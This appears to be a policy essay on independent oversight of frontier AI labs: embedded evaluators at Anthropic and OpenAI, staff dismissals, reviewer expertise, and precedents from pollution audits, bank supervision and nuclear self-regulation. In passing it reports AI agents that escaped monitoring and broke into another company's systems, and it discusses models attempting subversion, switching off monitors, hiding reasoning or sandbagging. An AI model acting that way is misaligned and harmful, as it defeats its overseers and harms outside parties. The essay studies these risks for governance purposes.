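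An outsider can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence and the researchers are defending their own conduct. Both sides could be partly right, since an employee can follow colleagues' working habits and still break a written rule. OpenAI has good reasons to protect information about an incident like this, because records of how the agents broke into other companies' systems could help someone repeat the attack. But it also had a reason to control what METR learned. Three weeks earlier, US senator Blumenthal had written to Altman about reports that the company had restricted independent auditing of its agents' behaviour (Blumenthal, 2026).

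The dismissals could discourage other reviewers even if OpenAI was justified. Korbak and colleagues write that if conduct that was normal last month is now a reason for dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". A cautious employee who doesn't know the rule will tell an outside investigator less than the rule allows. Nolan (2026) concludes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

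The law gives such employees only limited protection. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the relevant responsibility. METR is a private organisation, so the Act doesn't protect reports to it in the same way. By contrast, a Boeing engineer who makes findings for the FAA can talk to the regulator directly, and the 2020 law forbids managers from interfering.

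The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. That hasn't happened, and in November the company named METR as one of four outside groups that would work inside it. The researchers also asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with such groups. This would take little effort and would protect both the company's secrets and its staff. OpenAI could go further and require the Safety and Security Committee to hear both sides before the company dismisses anyone who reviews its safety cases or deals with outside investigators. The company could still fire a reviewer who had leaked secrets, but the executives whose work the reviewer had criticised wouldn't be the only judges.

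## Can outside reviewers placed inside a company stay independent?

An embedded evaluator is an outside reviewer who works inside an AI developer with some of the access an employee has. Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to such arrangements in autumn 2026. These reviewers depend on the company for entry and evidence, though not for promotion. METR, the nonprofit with the longest record of this work, has criticised Anthropic in public and kept its access. Staying independent will be harder when a reviewer concludes that a company should stop doing something profitable.

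### The agreements of autumn 2026

Until recently, outside testers usually saw a model only when it was finished and about to go on sale. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late to catch something like the Hugging Face incident, which happened during development. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model.

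In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". He compared them to the supervisors governments place in banks. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September, and both companies signed a White House accord that calls for outside evaluation.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. The team's six members have company hardware and desks. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) reports that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes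 that it can require them to remove certain sensitive material. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, which get less access and narrower rights to publish.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out the terms of agreements that OpenAI signed on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and the research lab Transluce. Apollo Research is looking at whether models could covertly work against their developer. METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and has a preliminary agreement to test the company's monitoring again. Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

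The table compares the three arrangements whose terms matter most for independence.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk assessment team | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run |
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | A first phase covering that run |
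| Who chooses the questions | Anthropic's pledge sets a broad remit: safety practices, incidents and alignment | Apollo had proposed the four claims it tests, and OpenAI agreed to them | METR, within the agreed run |
| Payment | None, but free use of models | Apollo bars staff with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it | None, but free use of models |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove confidential information, and METR can disclose that it did | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
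| Right to publish | Yes, with no company veto | Two reports, with limits on using what employees say | Yes, though OpenAI can ask for a delay |
| Power to act on findings | None | None | None |

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, offers a standard for judging these terms. Under this standard, evaluators should have no significant other business with the company, and their pay shouldn't depend on what they find. The company should take in several organisations with different expertise, give them the same access as its own senior risk assessors, and protect them from retaliation. It may remove sensitive information from their reports, but only within a time limit and for a few reasons, such as security or customers' privacy. Some signatories work for the evaluators METR and Transluce, so the letter partly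 reflects what evaluators want for themselves.

Anthropic comes close to the letter's standard on access, but only for one organisation. OpenAI has given access to more organisations, but less to each. Neither company has given evaluators the power to stop a training run or a release, and the letter doesn't ask for it. The letter does ask that evaluators be able to speak to the board without going through management, which would at least get their findings to people who have that power.

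### How Apollo tests a developer's claims

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that an evaluator try to verify or falsify the developer's specific safety claims. For example, if a company claims that none of its agents has ever tried to switch off its monitoring, the evaluator searches the records for an agent that did. A single example refutes the claim, and the company can't easily reply that the evaluator measured the wrong thing, because both sides agreed on the claim beforehand.

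The method fits safety cases well, but a company might offer only claims it expects to pass. Apollo got round this by publishing its own list first. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) appeared on 1 October, six weeks before the agreement with OpenAI, and names four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence to continue safely. They concern "subversion", in which a model tries to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors. In the pilot, OpenAI's side of the argument is roughly this:

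- Training didn't reward models for subversion.
- Demanding tests and red teams can't get a model to attempt it.
- No model has attempted it while OpenAI was using it internally.
- If a model reasoned about subversion, that reasoning would be detectable.

A team of six has four months to test these claims. Apollo will publish one report on the claim about what training rewarded and another on the remaining three claims. For the first stage, OpenAI is providing selected models, including unreleased ones and versions saved during training, along with training data, test results, records of changes to training, and behaviour that its monitors flagged. Apollo can run its own experiments and question the researchers. To test the claim about training, Apollo might look for tasks on which a model scored better by getting round a restriction, then check whether OpenAI noticed and how it responded.

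Apollo could refute the claim about internal use with a single transcript, but it can't prove the claim by reading more of them, because a clean sample only puts an upper limit on how often models attempt subversion. Automated searches can cover far more transcripts than people can read, but they help only if they can detect subversion. A clean result from internal use or red teaming is therefore weak evidence unless the claim that subversive reasoning would be detectable is true.

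The wording also changed slightly between Apollo's October list and the pilot. Apollo originally wanted developers to be able to say that subversive reasoning "would be detected", whereas the pilot tests whether it would be detectable. A company could pass the pilot's test with a transcript that any careful reader would find alarming, even if nobody at the company was reading them. Apollo is also assessing whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch such behaviour, so it may cover this gap.

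Under the most unusual term, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for two weeks in August, Apollo can publish this if the gap appears in the logs. If nobody kept the logs, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account, and might be able to report only that OpenAI declined.

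OpenAI has a fair reason for the rule, because an engineer may be mistaken or may know only part of what happened. But people often talk about things that nobody wrote down. A request for attestation may also reveal who talked, and OpenAI's staff had seen the company dismiss METR's former contact weeks earlier. Apollo's right to report a refusal is therefore important because it gives OpenAI a reason to confirm embarrassing truths, since a published refusal might look worse.

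### What METR found inside the companies

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's safety arguments for a year before the October agreement. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the company's claim that Claude Opus 4 posed a very low risk of sabotage. The reviewers read the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, and sample data from earlier alignment tests. They interviewed key employees, had the company complete a checklist of the assumptions its argument relied on, and asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the report.

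METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but not with all of its reasoning. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that the model might not need to write out a simple bad motive, and could be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would miss. METR thought this was unlikely, and that it wouldn't be dangerous in a model with such limited ability.

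An earlier draft of the review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones. The published version listed three significant problems and nine minor ones, largely because Anthropic had fixed some of the others. METR also persuaded the company to tell readers more about the evidence it had removed. The redactions were small, and METR thought they were justified. This is roughly how a good peer review works, but the stakes were modest because both sides already thought the model was too weak to be very dangerous.

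METR's next big exercise covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and information about how it used and monitored them. METR sorted the evidence under means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but couldn't make one that would be very hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months.

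The Hugging Face incident came two months after the report. It wasn't quite a rogue deployment in METR's sense, because OpenAI had started the agents itself. But OpenAI had taken part in METR's exercise and still wasn't monitoring the model that escaped. A reviewer's reasonable and timely warning may have no effect if nobody is required to act on it.

METR disclosed the concessions it made to get four competitors to take part. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could withdraw without METR saying so, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and dropped out. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solid nor very relevant to its conclusions. It says its dependence on good working relationships with the companies influenced its choices. But the companies had no right to approve the final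 report, which METR considered an improvement on some earlier arrangements.

METR has become more critical of Anthropic since then. METR (2026) reviewed one section of Anthropic's February risk report and wrote that it did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. METR thought the staff survey Anthropic cited was weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. After this review, Anthropic still let the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff work inside the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

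Two publications came out of those eleven weeks. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but said the models had plausibly crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds. The public version of Anthropic's report said that AI was speeding up the company's research, though not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which put the central estimate just under two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, a correction nobody outside the company could have made from the public report.

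The other publication estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

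In a year, METR had gone from small redactions that it agreed with to large ones that hid most of its best evidence. This is partly because a reviewer with better access sees more secrets and has more to leave out. Readers therefore have to trust METR more as its access improves. In late November, the chair of a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads the company's British and Irish business, replied on 4 December that Anthropic could not provide the unredacted report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Bank examiners' reports are secret too, but the agency that receives them can order the bank to change.

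### Is METR too close to Anthropic?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) responds to Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors by arguing that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those people. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to withdraw, and Gyges thinks METR probably would too under the same standard. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff for the job and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. In Gyges's view, presenting METR as a check on Anthropic is worse than useless because it looks like an attempt to avoid real oversight.

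METR takes no funding from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers, though it uses a lot of free tokens. This policy removes the most obvious way for a company to influence it, but reviewers may still become friends with the people they work beside, or find it awkward to publish harsh findings about them. METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest, but a reader who knows about a conflict still can't tell how much it changed a report.

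The best reply to Gyges is METR's record, including the May review that rejected part of Anthropic's argument. The record isn't conclusive, because outsiders see only what METR chose to publish, and METR has admitted to holding back a few unflattering claims, but it makes simple capture by the companies hard to believe. Companies also have more to lose than they did in the spring, because since September a company that dismissed its evaluators would be breaking a public promise. That weakens the view, held by a reader who commented on the Frontier Risk Report, that METR needed the relationship more than the companies did.

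Gyges is plainly right about authority. Anthropic's October terms, published a month after Gyges wrote, protect METR's right to publish but give it no power over the company's decisions. METR hardly disputes this, and has said that its four-company pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. Amodei's claim is harder to defend, because a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't ask its supervisor to leave.

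Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI chose credible evaluators when nobody forced it to, but says the arrangement doesn't meet Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention the promise, and he takes this as a sign that the company may be backing away from it. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down.

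OpenAI calls this a first phase, and there is a decent case for starting small. Six people can't inspect a whole company in four months, and a team with a clear question is more likely to finish. But a narrow scope is poorly suited to finding problems nobody expected. An evaluator free to explore the internal systems might have come across the agents' message board, but would have had no particular reason to if restricted to a single training run.

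### The auditors of Gujarat

Much better evidence on what keeps reviewers honest comes from Indian factories. Since the 1990s, the state of Gujarat has required its most polluting plants to hire outside auditors to measure their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system over two years.

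The researchers randomly put about half of 473 plants under new rules. They assigned auditors to these plants at random instead of letting the plants choose. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit. Other technicians went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the technicians'.

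Under the old rules, the auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust). The repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a reading that should have failed. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest ones improved.

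Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new rules than under the old ones. The difference therefore didn't come from replacing dishonest people with honest ones. This suggests that a company can't solve the problem just by picking evaluators of good character, although character presumably helps.

Anyone who wants to copy the experiment can't tell how much each change contributed, because the plants got them all together. Measuring soot is also easier than judging an AI model. A technician can go back to the same chimney with the same instrument, but no instrument shows whether the risk of sabotage is "very low".

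### Examiners who work at the bank

Amodei's chosen precedent is bank supervision, which has a mixed record. American regulators station examiners more or less permanently at the largest banks. The examiners can demand almost any record, and their agencies can order a bank to change its behaviour. These powers are much stronger than any METR has.

In 2009, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its supervisors hadn't done more about the risks that led to the financial crisis. His confidential *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* described staff who were afraid to contradict their superiors and who deferred too readily to the banks. Examiners needed the banks' cooperation to get information, so they avoided upsetting them. One official told Beim they had seen regulatory capture set in within three weeks. Beim recommended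 hiring expert examiners who weren't afraid to speak up and encouraging them to do so.

Beim relied on interviews at one institution just after a disaster, when everyone was looking for an explanation, and he couldn't compare resident examiners with visiting ones. But later events fit his account. In 2017, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, reviewed its own failure to stop Wells Fargo's staff from opening accounts that customers hadn't asked for. The agency's examiners had access to the bank and legal power over it, and in 2010 they knew of about 700 whistleblower complaints about its sales practices. They raised the matter with an executive, but the agency could find no record that they had followed it up properly. The scandal became public in 2016.

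Two larger studies suggest that who examines a bank matters and that supervision is still worth having. American law has federal and state examiners take turns at many state-chartered banks, which lets researchers compare their ratings of the same bank. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) found that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners seemed to worry more about the local economy, and the study didn't find that they were lenient in the hope of getting jobs at the banks. A reviewer can therefore be lenient without being corrupt. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) found that banks that got more attention from supervisors made safer loans without growing more slowly. Neither study isolates the effect of placing examiners inside a bank.

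### What the AI agreements are missing

METR's funding is the strongest part of the AI arrangements. In Gujarat, a plant could punish an honest auditor by withholding next year's fee. Anthropic can't do that to METR, but it can withhold access, which may do nearly as much harm to an organisation that exists to study frontier models.

Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators, as the plants did under the old rules. Nobody assigns evaluators at random or rotates them. There are good practical reasons for this, since few organisations can do the work, but every evaluator knows the company could choose someone else next time. If an outsider assigned evaluators from an agreed list of qualified organisations, they would have less incentive to please the company.

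Almost no one repeats outside evaluators' measurements. An evaluator's overall judgement of risk may be impossible to check directly, but many of the findings that support it can be checked. A second team could draw a fresh sample of transcripts, recount how many deployments the monitoring covers, or rerun an experiment on the same saved model. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that repeatable tests and expertise matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Apollo and METR are both looking for misaligned behaviour connected with training at OpenAI, so a large disagreement between them would be informative, but neither has the job of checking the other's work.

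Anthropic could fix this without publishing the evidence it wants to protect. It could let Apollo, under the same duty of confidentiality, re-examine a random tenth of what METR saw and publish only whether the two agreed. METR's staff would know that someone might repeat their work, which seems to have mattered a good deal in Gujarat. A parliamentary committee that can't see the evidence would at least know that a second team had checked some of it.

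A regulator that acts on the report is the hardest feature to supply voluntarily. Gujarat's dirtiest plants had a reason to clean up because the state could shut them down and truthful audits helped it find them. When METR reported that Anthropic had plausibly crossed a warning threshold, only people at Anthropic could act on the finding.

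## Who knows enough to judge an AI safety case?

Most people who could find flaws in AI safety cases work for the companies that write them. Training a frontier model takes more computing power than almost anyone else can afford, so people learn mainly by working at a developer how such models go wrong. A White House official said in September 2026 that the companies have the most expertise, as Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*.

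A few skilled outsiders can still find problems that large companies have missed. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. The holes that METR and Redwood Research reported in OpenAI's systems in October took two people three weeks to find. Because the work took so little time, the shortage is of people with the right skills more than of working hours.

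Those skills also go out of date. Goemans and colleagues had good reason to treat sandbagging as hypothetical in 2024, but a reviewer who still did so two years later would skip an essential check. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks because developers change their systems so often.

### What a reviewer has to be able to do

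A competent reviewer must first be able to trace each claim in a safety case to its evidence and notice when a test doesn't support the claim it is meant to support. QinetiQ failed at this stage when it signed the Nimrod safety case without reading the reports.

The reviewer then has to rerun the tests that matter most. If a developer says its model can't find security holes, the reviewer should be able to give the model better tools and a larger token allowance and see whether it still fails. This takes engineers, computing power and access to the model with its safeguards off. Rerunning tests is the easiest part of the job to hand to AI agents, although the best agents come from the companies under review.

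Noticing a hazard that a safety case omits is much harder than checking the entries in its hazard log. The reviewer needs to have seen enough real systems to ask, for instance, whether agents in separate test environments share any service through which they could pass messages. Someone who has run such environments might think of this question within an hour, while an excellent auditor from another industry might never think of it.

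Finally, the reviewer has to be able to refuse to approve a safety case. This depends partly on knowledge, since a reviewer who is unsure of the science will tend to give the company the benefit of the doubt. It also depends on whether the reviewer can refuse without losing their job.

Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors, with a basic certificate and extra ones for specialities such as biosecurity. An exam on terminology would mostly test the first ability. A better exam would give candidates a realistic safety case with several planted flaws, including a missing hazard, and count how many they found. Because the knowledge goes out of date quickly, the examiners would have to write new cases every few months to keep the certificate current.

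### Who could employ the reviewers

Governments can offer reviewers legal backing and access to secret intelligence, but they can seldom match industry pay. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than 100 technical staff, and the 2025 spending review set aside £240 million for it. Its job advertisements that year offered salaries of up to about £145,000, which is very high for the British civil service. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness at $555,000 a year plus shares.

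The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is in a weaker position. Congress gave its predecessor up to $10 million in 2024, and federal rules keep most civil servants' salaries below about $200,000. The EU AI Office has more than 125 staff, but many of them don't work on frontier model safety, and it hired many of its technical specialists on the EU's pay scale for contract staff.

Equipment is easier to obtain than qualified reviewers. Insurance Journal's *Nvidia Pledges $250 Million to UK AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that Nvidia will give Britain $250 million worth of computing over five years for AI security research. This would let British researchers rerun more tests, but it wouldn't show them which tests a developer left out.

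METR, a nonprofit, has grown quickly. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), it said each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. By August 2026, it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says it used donations to hire researchers from leading PhD programmes, as well as operations and policy staff. Recent graduates can learn fast, but they are unlikely to have run a frontier training project. METR also disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but a reviewer that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target.

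Governments already use this expertise. METR, for example, has a small contract to advise the EU AI Office on assessing loss-of-control risks. This is sensible while specialists are scarce, but it means that a regulator and a company may both rely on the judgement of the same few people and miss any risk that METR overlooks.

Large commercial firms have plenty of auditors, but few of them know frontier models. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI told Curi that many existing evaluations measure performance and neglect things like how often a model writes insecure code. Financial auditors often treat a client that provides 10% or 15% of their fees as a threat to their independence. Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor of frontier AI might struggle to stay below that limit because there are few developers. They also worry that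 auditors will turn down the riskiest systems for fear of being sued, so they suggest limited legal protection for honest work.

| Employer | Money and staff | Advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £240 million set aside in 2025; over 100 technical staff | The largest government team of specialists | Developers choose whether to cooperate |
| US CAISI | Up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024 | Links to American security agencies | Small budget and limited pay |
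| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff, not all on frontier models | Legal powers over developers | Recruiting specialists on EU pay scales |
| METR | About $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026 | Experience inside several developers | Relies on donors and on access that companies control |
| Commercial auditors | Large firms, few frontier specialists | Established audit methods | The company under review is usually the client |
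| Developers | Far larger budgets; $555,000 plus shares for one senior safety post | Current knowledge of the models | Reviewers judge their own employer |

Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics to fill some of the gap, since universities have many people who have the technical skills and don't work for a developer. Within a year or two, that would probably produce enough people to rerun tests. Learning to see what is missing from a safety case takes longer, and the nuclear industry had to build institutions for it.

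### How the nuclear industry built its expertise

British nuclear regulators expect an operator to be an "intelligent customer". The operator may buy a safety analysis from a contractor, but it must employ people who know why it needs the work, can specify it, and can judge the result. Otherwise it would be responsible for a reactor it didn't understand. An AI developer that has AI agents write its safety cases similarly needs enough people who could spot a bad one.

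The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) puts inspectors at each nuclear power station. These resident inspectors work at the site every day, so they learn what normal operation looks like and notice when something changes. The NRC normally moves them within seven years to stop them from getting too close to the operator. The inspectors keep their knowledge of reactors when they move, and a newcomer looks at the old site afresh.

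Operators built a third source of expertise after part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A presidential commission called for strict government rules and told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence as well. Two months later, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill studied INPO in 2010 as a possible model for offshore drilling, and its figures date from that year.

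INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. Each team had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. They spent two weeks studying data from the site, two weeks at the site, and another week or two writing and discussing their findings. The inspections also trained the visiting engineers, who took what they learned back to their own plants.

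INPO had about 400 employees and a budget of $99 million. The operators paid for it according to how many reactors they owned. INPO matched industry salaries, which the commission thought was why it had avoided the gap in expertise that often affects government inspectors. The commission doubted that regulators of offshore drilling would ever know as much as the drilling companies.

INPO graded each plant from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 operators in a private room and read out every grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. A 5 meant the plant had to shut down, though INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. Claims Journal (2010) quotes the chairman of American Electric Power as saying he always knew what was happening at his nuclear plant's two reactors and was less sure about some of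 his coal-fired units.

Operators also paid lower insurance premiums for plants with better grades. They jointly own the insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which covers damage to their plants and the cost of power interruptions. NEIL's staff could look at the grades in INPO's office but couldn't take copies. An operator that left INPO would have had to show NEIL that it had equally good oversight from somewhere else, and none ever tried.

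INPO was influential at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where it supplied much of the expert criticism, but it took a government order to stop the reactors. From 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems, including staff asleep on the job. INPO's letters and extra inspections did not fix them, and after more than two years of warnings the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. An industry panel that INPO had convened condemned the owner's plan for restarting it, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

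### Hostages of each other

In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees explains why competing executives put up with this. Before Three Mile Island, each operator behaved like "an island unto itself". The accident showed them that a meltdown at the worst plant could turn the public and the government against every other plant, however well run. Careful operators therefore had to make sure that the careless ones improved.

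Nuclear operators also have a financial stake in each other's safety. Under American law, if an accident causes more harm to the public than the plant's own insurance covers, every operator has to contribute up to about $160 million for each reactor it owns.

Rees based the book on well over 100 interviews, which makes it the best account of how INPO worked from the inside, but people in a successful organisation may give it too much credit. Plants did become safer, as automatic emergency shutdowns fell sharply and the industry cut collective radiation accident rates by a factor of six from the 1980s. The NRC tightened its own rules over the same period, so nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to INPO. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has faulted INPO for inspecting some plants too gently and has asked whether a body funded by the industry can be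 impartial. James Ellis, then INPO's president, described the institute as independent of its board and members, but the board consisted mostly of the members' chief executives.

Secrecy made INPO's reviewers more candid but left outsiders no way to check their work. The national commission also warned against giving the job to an industry's lobbyists. The American Petroleum Institute wrote safety standards for drilling while campaigning against regulation, and an industry representative told the commission that the institute's standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator".

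### An insurer owned by the developers

In September 2026, Trout, Kvist and Dattani's *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* proposed a mutual insurer for frontier AI that the developers would own together. It would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pay for shared safety research. Such an insurer could also employ reviewers at industry salaries without making them depend on a single developer.

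*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) sets out the theory. Insurance makes a company less careful because somebody else pays for its accidents, a problem called moral hazard. But an insurer can also make its customers more careful by inspecting them, charging dangerous ones more, or refusing to cover them. Insurance reduces harm overall only if this effect outweighs the moral hazard.

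Suppose five developers share all their losses equally, and one has an accident that costs $5 billion. That company pays only $1 billion, so it has less reason to be careful than if it had to pay the full amount. The other four pay $4 billion between them for an accident they couldn't prevent, so they have a strong reason to want inspectors inside the fifth company and to charge it more if the inspectors find something wrong. Without competent inspectors, sharing losses would only reduce each developer's incentive to be careful.

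Trout thinks the potential is greatest for catastrophes that harm people who aren't customers, because a company loses fewer sales over those. Some developers may also be "judgment-proof", meaning they couldn't pay for the worst harm they might cause and so have too little reason to prevent it. Trout recommends that the law require insurance against such catastrophes, in a way that encourages a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual. A company couldn't meet the requirement by insuring itself through a subsidiary. An insurer without competitors would have no need to win customers by charging too little or inspecting too leniently. Trout doesn't expect any of this to happen without a law.

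Brundage and colleagues, however, think insurance is more likely to help with the ordinary risks of using AI systems than with the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models, including catastrophes. An insurer can learn to price events that happen often. *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, published by AI Frontiers, makes a similar case for outside insurers. It points out that American car insurers fund crash-test ratings and want them to be accurate because they pay the claims. But an AI insurer would have no claims data for the worst accidents, whereas car insurers see thousands of crashes a day.

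The incentives of AI developers match those of nuclear operators only in part:

- **Reputation.** A bad enough accident would probably bring strict rules for every developer. After a smaller one, customers might just switch to a competitor, who would gain from it.
- **Property.** NEIL mainly insures the operators' own plants, and a reactor accident can destroy an asset worth billions. In the Hugging Face incident, the break-in was at another company and OpenAI's models were undamaged.
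- **Size of the pool.** Dozens of plants shared the nuclear risk. A handful of developers would share this one, and a single new jailbreak could cause losses at all of them.
- **Compulsion.** Federal rules require reactor owners to carry at least $1.06 billion of property insurance. AI developers can leave a voluntary mutual if its inspectors become inconvenient.

Changes in the law could make the match closer. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a scheme in which the rest of the industry would pay for harm that the responsible company couldn't afford. Developers would then have a financial reason to watch their rivals. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) also favours a mutual, on the grounds that ordinary insurers are unlikely to provide most of the money needed for AI catastrophes. It would add catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if the disaster happens. No such fund could cover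 the very worst outcomes, and liability would do little to deter a developer from risking a disaster that left nobody to claim compensation.

Trout, Kvist and Dattani all work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance, though it didn't fund Trout's 2025 paper. A mutual still looks worth trying for incidents on the scale of the Hugging Face break-in, which harm outsiders and happen often enough for insurers to learn from them. The White House might welcome one too. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes the White House's voluntary agreement with developers as a path towards self-regulation. INPO's record at Peach Bottom suggests that a mutual would also need the backing of a regulator.

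### Moving between reviewer and company

Borrowing engineers from industry, as INPO did, keeps reviewers' knowledge current, but they may be judging former colleagues or future employers. Paul Christiano's career shows how small the AI safety field is. He worked on alignment at OpenAI, founded the research centre where METR began, led safety work at the US government's AI institute, and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September 2026. Curi reports that he is married to one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident. METR says he joined the board after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee also recently left to work at METR.

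Studies of other fields find both benefits and harm when officials move to private employers. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), deHaan, Kedia and colleagues followed 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Those who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher in their cases, perhaps because winning showed employers their skill, though some groups showed signs of leniency. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Tabakovic and Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them, and that these patents seemed to be of lower quality.

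Differences between the jobs may explain the results. A lawyer builds a reputation by winning cases in public. A patent examiner makes thousands of decisions that hardly anyone checks, and so risks little by being lenient towards a possible employer. An AI reviewer who publishes critical findings is more like the lawyer, while one who privately approves safety cases is more like the examiner. If that is right, publishing reviewers' reasoning and having a second team recheck some of their work would reduce capture without excluding experienced people.

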